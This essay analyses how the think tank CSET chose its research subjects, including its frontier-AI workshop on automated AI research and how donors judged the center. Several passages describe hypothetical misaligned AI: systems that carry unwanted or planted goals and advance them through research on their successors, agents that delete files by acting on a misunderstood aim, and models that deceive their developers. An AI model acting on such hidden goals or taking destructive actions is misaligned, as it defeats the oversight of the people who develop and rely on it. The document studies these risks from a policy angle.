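The safety classifier's precision of 73 percent and recall of 80 percent suggest that the true number of safety papers is about 91 percent of the number flagged (0.73 ÷ 0.80). But ETO explains that the classifier is run only on papers that other CSET models have already labeled as AI. The main AI classifier misses about 13 percent of AI papers. If it misses safety papers at the same rate, the two steps together find only about 70 percent of them (0.87 × 0.80), which raises the estimate to about 104 percent of the number flagged (0.73 ÷ 0.70). The false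 positives and missed papers nearly cancel out, so an overall count could be fairly accurate even though many individual labels are wrong.

Comparisons between countries are less reliable. The labels cover English-language papers published after 2009, according to CSET, so they miss safety research published only in Chinese. A low total for China could reflect either a lack of interest in safety or the language filter.

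The classifier's broad definition of safety is a bigger obstacle to measuring work on misalignment. A study of unfair lending software and an experiment on whether a model deceives its developers can both count as safety research, so the total could double without any new papers on loss of control. ETO acknowledges that there is "no objectively correct answer" to whether some papers belong.

Paper counts leave out companies' private research and work that appears only on websites such as the Alignment Forum, where many misalignment researchers post their results. CSET could still get a better estimate by labeling research on deception or loss of control separately from the rest of AI safety. It already used a language model to identify papers on chip design and could use a similar prompt here.

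### From accidents to frontier AI

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the risks of general-purpose AI systems a pressing question in Washington. In July 2023 CSET and Google DeepMind hosted a workshop on where frontier AI might move next and how officials could manage its dangers before they fully understood them. The workshop led to the report *Skating to Where the Puck Is Going*.

CSET continued to emphasize China in its contributions to this debate. In December 2023, senators held forums on AI risk and on AI and national security. Huey-Meei Chang, one of three CSET participants, briefed the senators on China's AI research and its pursuit of AGI.

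In 2024 CSET published a three-part guide to large language models, an explainer on how researchers evaluate them, and *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report on AI agents. An agent is a system that pursues complicated goals with some independence, such as by using software. Agents make misalignment more dangerous because they can act directly on a mistaken aim. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that misunderstands a request might delete a company's files before anyone notices.

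Even so, the seven team summaries in CSET's 2025 annual report don't mention misalignment or loss of control. They cover AI governance, cyberattacks, biological threats, the workforce, data tools, military AI and China's pursuit of AGI. The main exception that year was a July workshop on AI systems that help build better AI, which Toner described in her opening letter.

### When AI builds AI

The closed-door workshop lasted a day and a half and included participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following January. Only four of the 14 authors had posts at CSET at the time of the workshop. The others included Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and Saif Khan, who had left CSET and was working at the Institute for Progress (IFP).

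CSET has considered two main ways that automating AI research could be dangerous. First, people might understand and control less of the work, because AI systems would produce more of it and researchers would have less time to check it. Second, AI might improve too quickly for companies, governments or the public to respond. Competition would make both problems worse, since a company that slowed down to check its systems could fall behind.

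Several participants also worried about misalignment. A system might acquire unwanted goals by accident in training, or because someone deliberately put them there. If it then did much of the research on its successors, it could use that work to advance those goals. Toner and colleagues called this risk "more speculative," but it is much closer to loss of control than anything in CSET's early papers on accidents.

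Participants agreed that AI companies were using their best models to develop better ones, often before releasing them. One researcher said models could do some well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company was using internal tools to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models. These were anecdotes about tasks that suited AI, and the report cited a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down in some cases.

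Participants disagreed about what would happen next. Toner and colleagues described four possibilities:

| Model | What AI automates | Effect on AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share of the research, and eventually all of it | Each improvement speeds up the next, and people drop out of the process |
| Fizzle | A growing share of the research | Improvements become too small to sustain the acceleration, and capabilities level off |
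| Amdahl's law | Some tasks but not others | The remaining human work limits the pace |
| Expanding pie | Many existing tasks, while new human tasks keep appearing | Progress may be very fast, but people remain central |

Amdahl's law comes from computer science and is simple to calculate. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*]

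If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times faster, research as a whole goes only 3.6 times faster, because people still do the other 20 percent at their old speed. Even if AI did its part instantly, research would go only five times faster. A hundredfold speedup would require automating at least 99 percent of the work. The disagreement is therefore largely about the last few percent of the work, such as choosing which research program to pursue.

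New evidence may not settle the disagreement between skeptics and people who expect rapid AI progress, because each side could explain away the other's evidence. At the time of the workshop, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. A skeptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting rapid progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. A skeptic could also dismiss the tasks AI had already automated as the easy ones.

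Participants also disagreed about whether an AI system that excels at AI research would be equally capable in other fields. Some thought it obviously would be. Others expected it to need new data for each field, or long rounds of trial and error in the physical world. If the second group is right, governments could have time to act between the automation of AI research and its largest effects on society.

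Despite these disputes, participants broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion" was possible and worth preparing for now. The workshop also helped the two camps understand each other and led to a joint essay by people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects slower change. Identifying where they agreed was useful because officials often hear from only one camp at a time.

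The workshop produced no strong policy recommendations. Toner and colleagues concentrated on getting better information, such as how long a task AI can complete, how far companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones, and how quickly training methods are improving. They described AI research as a progression from engineering to running experiments, generating ideas and finally setting strategy. They knew of no tests for generating ideas or setting strategy, and warned that data on these might appear only shortly before full automation.

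The policy options included requiring companies to disclose some of this information, protecting whistleblowers, and managing the risks of models that companies use only internally. Mandatory disclosure might lead company lawyers to restrict the informal sharing that already took place. This work, CSET's most direct on loss of control, also considered how to stay ahead of competitors, which is closer to CSET's usual subjects. Those options included gathering intelligence on foreign AI companies and limiting rivals' access to computing power to slow their automation of research.

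Axios highlighted the report that same month (CSET, *1 big thing*, 2026), and Toner commented on the subject for TIME in August (CSET, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, 2026). By then the debate had become more urgent. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had called on the U.S. government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for IFP, examined the employees' case and made 23 policy recommendations. The CSET workshop had identified the problem early, but the IFP paper, which CSET's former chip specialist helped write, offered a more detailed plan.

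### A frontier AI team without a lead

CSET advertised for someone to lead a frontier AI team in *Research or Senior Fellow* (2025), which was open for applications from October 13 to November 10, 2025. At that point, the center was "planning" to expand its work on AI accidents and loss of control. When it advertised for a lead again in May 2026, the expansion was supposedly under way.

CSET's July 2026 staff list shows no frontier AI lead, and the post was still open that autumn. The center was also recruiting analysts for frontier AI, which it described as a new research area. In mid-September, the menu of research areas on its website still did not include it. CSET staff had published on the subject, but the new team had no visible body of work of its own.

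The planned research would cover Chinese frontier AI, increasingly capable agents, conflicting evidence about capabilities and risks, and the computing power frontier systems need. The team would also examine the prospects for AGI and "superintelligence," meaning AI far more capable than people in every field. CSET wants the team to explain why experts disagree and what that means for policy, much as the 2025 workshop did.

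Two of the four main topics, China and computing power, fit CSET's existing expertise. Loss of control is not a main topic, but the advertisement lists it among the debates a candidate might know about. A lead who knew that debate well could make it central, especially under the heading of conflicting evidence about risks, while a lead hired for expertise in Chinese AI might barely cover it.

### How AI safety donors judged CSET

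Some donors who want to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe have doubted that CSET is a good use of their money. Nuño Sempere (2021) gave one of the more favorable assessments in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*. Longtermists give great weight to how present choices affect future generations, so they care especially about preventing human extinction. Sempere found CSET's work lucid and its congressional testimony thoughtful, and judged that it was doing what a competent think tank should.

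Sempere thought CSET could grow quickly because it did not look specifically for effective altruists, though this meant its employees might not share longtermists' aims. Sempere also saw value in CSET's papers on chips and immigration but noted that they accepted the idea of an AI race with China. Sempere couldn't say whether CSET's advice made such a race safer or more intense, which would matter to a donor worried about one.

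The assessment was tentative and relied partly on Open Philanthropy's willingness to keep funding the center. Without that, Sempere would still have considered the work valuable but would have been fairly uncertain whether it was a good investment compared with the alternatives. The review is therefore weak independent support for the funder's decision.

Another reviewer, writing for AI safety donors in 2021, described CSET as mainly concerned with near-term AI issues. The *Key Concepts* papers seemed very basic to the reviewer, though still relevant to extreme risks, and *AI Accidents* seemed to tie safety research to near-term threats. Those descriptions are fair, but the papers were for policymakers who had never studied machine learning, so a researcher already worried about extinction would not learn much from them.

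In 2024, an individual donor compared 28 organizations, most of them working on AI policy, and decided against funding CSET. The donor's first reason was that CSET already had plenty of money. The donor also considered most of its publications tangential to extinction risk, found some too vague to act on, and thought research on helping the U.S. military use AI was probably harmful. CSET reportedly had considerable political influence, but the donor could not find any benefit from it. The donor thought CSET's public work was poor and doubted that its private work was better.

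The donor's complaint about subject matter is well supported, because safety reports were a small share of CSET's output and few of them dealt with misalignment. The judgment about quality is less well supported, because the donor had only looked briefly at the publications. The donor also wanted advocacy for strict limits on AI and judged CSET's work accordingly. CSET says it does not lobby, so it was bound to do badly by that standard.

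People responding to the donor's comparison pointed out that policy groups often do work they can't discuss publicly. This could matter a great deal for CSET, which briefs officials hundreds of times a year. An official who trusts its analysis of Chinese military contracts may also listen to its warnings about automated AI research, but might never agree to meet a group known only for predicting extinction. Still, donors can't credit CSET for private conversations without some evidence of what it said or what officials did afterward.

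*When AI Builds AI* is better evidence in CSET's favor, though it appeared after all three assessments. It dealt directly with loss of control, and CSET persuaded company researchers, government experts and people with opposing views of AI to take part. A specialist safety group might have written a more forceful report, but it would probably have found it harder to bring them together.

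## How CSET's research questions are chosen

According to its funding policy, CSET takes some research questions from policymakers and other leaders, and its staff propose others where they think more data or analysis would help those people. CSET doesn't publish the proportions, which would be hard to work out because a fellow who regularly briefs officials usually knows what worries them before writing a proposal.

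Toner explained the process to Wiblin and Harris in July 2019, when CSET was about six months old. Most of the work would be projects lasting several months each. Topics came from officials' concerns, and staff then chose the framing and the exact question that seemed most useful. CSET also took on quick jobs when a particular agency or office wanted a specific answer. Its leaders had chosen to start with AI because officials wanted to know more about it and it seemed likely to have large effects within a few years. They had also considered biotechnology, but thought the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins was already doing that work very well.

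*CSET at Three*, the center's review of its first three years, reports that lawmakers asked CSET experts for advice on provisions of three defense and intelligence laws. When the Biden administration was considering controls on outbound investment, CSET itself asked how officials would enforce them and whether they had the data to do so, Toner told ChinaTalk. Other needs were much simpler. One agency used a CSET explainer on the terms "generative AI," "large language models" and "foundation models" to decide which one to put in an influential policy document.

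Staff proposals need support from CSET's leaders and compete for the data team's time, so those that can reuse existing data have an advantage. By the end of its third year, CSET had spent more than 40,000 hours cleaning and labeling data, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. Murdick told Schneider that CSET always started with a policy problem and then built the tool.

Long-term funding gave staff unusual freedom to choose their research questions. In CSET's August 2021 announcement of new funding, Murdick said the agenda was "shaped by experts." Khan had several years to study chipmaking, a subject that Murdick said usually made policymakers' eyes roll back in their heads. A group funded by short contracts could hardly have paid for that. But whoever approves projects has more power when an organization has no clients, so the interests of CSET's directors matter a lot.

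Some of CSET's funding was for a particular subject. The Hewlett Foundation supported the January 2020 launch of its CyberAI project, on AI and cybersecurity. In a second interview, which 80,000 Hours published in November 2025, Toner said CSET keeps the small amount of industry money it accepts well away from its findings, and takes care not to write what its philanthropic funders might like to hear. Those precautions protect the findings, but a foundation that funds a cybersecurity program openly influences which questions CSET studies before the research begins.

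### How strong the focus is

Chips account for a smaller share of CSET's reports than the fame of its chip work suggests. In its first three years, CSET published 165 reports and "more than 10" analyses of chip supply chains. If there were 11 or 12 of these analyses, all counted among the reports, chips made up about 7 percent of the total. The safety reports on Toner's page, an incomplete list, made up just under 3 percent of CSET's output through 2023. The gap between chips and safety was therefore modest in number of reports.

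The research CSET chose to advertise is more lopsided. *CSET at Three* has six "spotlight" sections on CSET's research. Four cover foreign talent, the AI workforce, chip supply chains and China, and the other two cover CyberAI and the Map of Science. None is about accidents, although CSET's plans for 2022 and beyond included research on when and why AI systems fail.

China also appears in five of the seven team summaries in CSET's annual report for 2025: those for military applications, cybersecurity, data, governance, and Peer Watch, which studies rival countries. The biotechnology and workforce summaries don't mention it. This count is crude, since a mention may refer to a year's work or a single briefing, but it suggests that nearly the whole center is interested in competition with China, while smaller groups within it study chips and foreign talent.

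### Four explanations

At least four explanations could account for this pattern, and each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| **Staff and data:** CSET's people and datasets made some questions cheap to answer | Subjects match existing skills and data, and new ones appear only after new staff arrive |
| **Founders' choice:** the founders and funder picked the subjects and hired for them | The subjects appear in plans before most of the staff do |
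| **Official demand:** policymakers asked about China, workers and chips | CSET's subjects change when officials' concerns change |
| **Missing evidence:** before about 2023 there was little data on misalignment to analyze | Work on misalignment starts to grow soon after 2023 |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, the founders might have chosen talent and China because officials were already asking about them, and then hired people who made further work on those subjects easier.

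### What the founders planned

The founders chose these subjects before CSET had hired most of its staff; it had two employees in December 2018. The next month, Open Philanthropy listed the goals of its grant, which included assessing technology in countries of interest to American policymakers. Open Philanthropy attributed that goal to CSET, whose staff reviewed the grant page before publication, so it probably came from Matheny and his team rather than the funder.

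Matheny gave more detail on February 28, 2019, in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*. He described three lines of research:

- how countries compare in AI, judged by their investment, publications, data and hardware
- talent and knowledge, including trade and workforce policy and how to prevent theft
- how AI affects other strategic technologies, such as cyber, and how competing nations can avoid accidents and miscalculation

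CSET's later work on talent, chips and China fits easily into the first two lines. Matheny announced them about seven months before the center published its first papers and about five months before Toner described it as a 30-person group, so the staff and data CSET accumulated later can't have caused that choice.

This evidence is weakened by the fact that the grant page listing the goal also names Murdick and Hannas, the founding specialists in data and Chinese science. Matheny may have thought of these subjects partly because he knew whom he could recruit. A few people would still have made the choice at the start.

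Schneider suggested to Toner that the security risks of China's progress in AI had been "completely off the radar" for donors like Open Philanthropy until Matheny, whom they trusted, persuaded them. This is a guess, but it fits the grant page, where the funder's own worries were about accidents and arms races. By 2022, Murdick was telling Schneider that Open Philanthropy valued CSET for tracking AI around the world and spotting shortages of talent, so it may have come to appreciate these subjects after agreeing to fund them.

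These subjects went together because, as Toner told 80,000 Hours, CSET started in 2019 with talent, data and computing power, the inputs to AI. That is a sensible place to start for anyone who wants to know which countries can build advanced AI. CSET (2026) still lists the same three as the foundations of AI on its reports page. It did less work on data than on the other two, perhaps partly because Toner argued in 2019 that China's huge stock of consumer data would be of little use for most security purposes.

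The founders' choice doesn't explain why CSET paid so little attention to accidents, since Matheny's plan included them too. In the same interview, he warned that people should worry more about how brittle AI systems were than how powerful they were. CSET put cyber and accidents in the same line of research, but cyber became a project with its own staff, while accidents led to a handful of papers. The founding team included two cyber specialists and nobody with a background in technical AI safety, which supports the staffing explanation. But cyber also had money from the Hewlett Foundation, and this one case can't show whether staffing or funding mattered more.

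### What officials asked for

Officials wanted this research. In 2019 Toner said that much of CSET's work concerned competition with China because its audience talked about it, and that the talent project answered a question "lots of people wanted to know about." That year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to examine the risks of dealing with China, sent Toner questions before a hearing. The questions were so close to CSET's current work that she took many of her answers from colleagues' draft reports.

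The match shows that CSET and the commission had similar interests, but the drafts existed before the questions arrived. CSET's leaders also helped to shape what officials in Washington wanted. While running the center, Matheny served on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had also set up. In CSET's *Eye on AI* (2020), he discussed that commission's recommendations on export controls and AI safety, and CSET later said its chip research had contributed to the final report. When officials who have read CSET's work ask for more, their interest results partly from CSET's earlier choices.

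CSET's work on chips is hard to explain by demand from officials. In 2019, CSET found "shockingly little research" on the strategic importance of chips, and Murdick's remark about rolling eyes suggests that few officials were asking for any. He credited Khan with discovering that chipmaking equipment was the weak point in China's supply chain. Matheny had already put hardware on the agenda, so most likely the founders picked the broad subject, Khan found the useful question within it, and most officials became interested afterward. CSET's 2025 workshop on automated AI research also covered a subject that, according to Toner, was largely absent from policy conversations.

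Officials' requests also covered safety. In 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that sets technical standards, asked for public advice on AI standards, and CSET recommended both technical standards for safety and reliability and a national center for testing AI products. If demand from officials alone had set CSET's agenda, requests like this should have led to a larger program on accidents.

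Demand explains the lack of early work on loss of control much better than it explains the small number of papers on accidents. When Wiblin asked Toner in 2019 whether anyone in Washington was thinking about AI systems that could reason generally and act in unfamiliar situations, she described "a healthy skepticism" there. She found the subject interesting to read about on weekends, but said it wasn't "in our wheelhouse" because CSET concentrated on decisions that officials would face soon.

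CSET also had to consider its reputation. Toner told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that people stop listening to a group if they expect every paper to conclude that AI risks are very high and require severe measures. CSET depended on officials' trust, so it had some reason to avoid a subject that officials considered far-fetched, even if its own staff took it seriously.

### What staff and data made easy

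CSET's method suited some questions better than others from the beginning. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that the data team was there to test the hypothesis that papers, investment records, job advertisements and résumés contained insights the intelligence agencies had missed because the material was public. Such records usually include a country or an employer, so researchers can easily ask who is ahead or where people work, but the records contain almost no information about whether an AI system has the aims its developers intended.

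Even so, much of CSET's best-known work took a lot of effort. Khan was a lawyer, not a chip engineer, when he started. The talent researchers had to collect much of their evidence themselves, partly through surveys. *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, a CSET paper that Zwetsloot wrote with Roxanne Heston and Zachary Arnold, set out an agenda for future research by listing what policymakers needed to know about talent and didn't, rather than by starting with a dataset and looking for a use for it.

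These cases suggest that CSET worked hard to enter a few subjects and then found further studies of them easier, rather than simply doing what was easy from the start. For instance, after it had learned to collect and sort Chinese military contracts in 2021, a second study using them needed less preparation than a first study of anything else would have.

CSET tried to recruit more technical staff in its first year. In the 2019 interview, Toner said the center was looking for a full-time fellow with deep knowledge of machine-learning research and was meanwhile consulting two non-resident fellows at leading AI laboratories. Matheny's first team also included people who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, though their former job titles suggest that most of them worked on policy. Even so, CSET had contacts who could have told it a lot about misalignment if it had decided to study the subject.

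### Whether there was evidence to study

Toner told ChinaTalk that CSET turned toward frontier AI when it did because the subject had become "amenable to CSET's evidence-based methods." For years, she said, there had been a "giant gulf" between the systems people could test and the future ones they worried about. Over the previous two years the gulf had narrowed, so researchers could look at current systems and extrapolate.

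This is plausible, but Toner said it in 2025, looking back. In 2019 she said the reason was that general-purpose reasoning had no bearing on decisions officials would soon have to make. Both reasons could have mattered, since officials are also unlikely to face decisions soon about a danger for which there is no evidence. Still, the 2019 statement is better evidence of what CSET's leaders were thinking at the time.

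CSET could also have gathered its own evidence. By the end of its third year it had run nine surveys, including one in 2020 that asked people in the AI industry how they felt about working with the Defense Department. It could have asked the same people about loss of control. It had also created Foretell, a website where nearly 2,000 people made more than 27,000 forecasts on 113 questions about technology and security. Surveys and forecasts would have produced opinions instead of measurements of AI behavior, but they could have shown officials how much the experts disagreed. Showing that disagreement was one of the main achievements of the 2025 workshop.

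The CyberAI team ran experiments on a leading language model before ChatGPT existed. For *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), the team tested how well OpenAI's GPT-3 could write disinformation and surveyed people to find out how persuasive the results were. CSET was therefore able to study advanced models, but this research was about misuse. GPT-3 could do so little on its own that it offered little evidence about misalignment.

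If missing evidence had been the main obstacle, work on misalignment should have grown soon after 2023. CSET co-hosted its first frontier AI workshop in July 2023, which is consistent with that explanation. But it didn't advertise for a frontier AI lead until October 2025, and misalignment doesn't appear in any of the seven team summaries for 2025. The two-year delay suggests that something else also held the work back, such as a lack of suitable staff or of interest among the center's leaders.

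### Differences between the teams

Biotechnology is the clearest case of CSET choosing a subject first. The center left it out in 2019 but launched a biotechnology program in August 2021. Murdick, the director, told Schneider that he had felt strongly about the field and that CSET now had seed funding for it. With that funding, CSET put together a team, which by 2025 was advising officials from four foreign governments on risky biological research. CSET can evidently enter a field outside its original expertise when it wants to and has the money.

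Peer Watch supports the staffing explanation, because its China specialists treated AGI mainly as a contest between countries. In 2026 the team planned to study how Chinese leaders are trying to align AI tools with their political and social preferences. That question suits people who read Chinese and know the Communist Party, but it concerns political control of AI rather than the risk of people losing control of it.

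CSET teams that share an audience don't all share a subject. In 2025 the biotechnology team briefed congressional staff and national security agencies, and the workforce team gave congressional briefings, yet neither team's summary mentions China. Congress and the agencies contain many offices, each with its own questions, so there was demand for almost anything CSET could do well. Demand therefore can't by itself explain why CSET chose some subjects over others.

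### The 2025 strategic review

CSET reconsidered its agenda after Toner took over in September 2025 and settled on four priorities for 2026. The web version of its annual report lists them.

| Priority | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|
| Do more analysis of the U.S. and Chinese technology ecosystems | Staff and data |
| Continue studying how the United States can responsibly use AI for national security | Official demand |
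| Invest in Project Atlas | Staff and data |
| Expand work on the security and governance of frontier AI | Leaders' choice, with some support for missing evidence |

CSET decided to do more work on China even though official demand had become less certain, which suggests that it doesn't simply follow the White House when choosing subjects. In December 2025, Toner told ChinaTalk that U.S. policy toward China was unclear and that people outside the technology world weren't sure competition was still the main goal of national security policy. But CSET already had the translators, contract records and chip data it needed to expand its China work, and Congress was still interested. The chairman of the House committee on China had spoken at CSET's conference that October.

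Demand is easier to see in the work on military use of AI. Toner said officials valued CSET's research on the subject partly because it was public. The Pentagon's internal reports are often classified and hard to share, while anyone can send a colleague a link to CSET's work. Project Atlas grew out of the data team's existing tools, but it also had $2 million from Google.org. None of the four explanations includes funding for a particular project as a reason to choose it.

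The choice of frontier AI followed the same order of events as in 2019. Toner, a new director with a strong interest in the subject, made it a priority and then tried to hire for it. She described the job to 80,000 Hours before CSET advertised it, even though most of her staff were not "AGI-pilled." The existing staff therefore didn't determine this choice, but they do limit how quickly CSET can act on it, because CSET had teams ready to start on the other three priorities but still had to hire for frontier AI.
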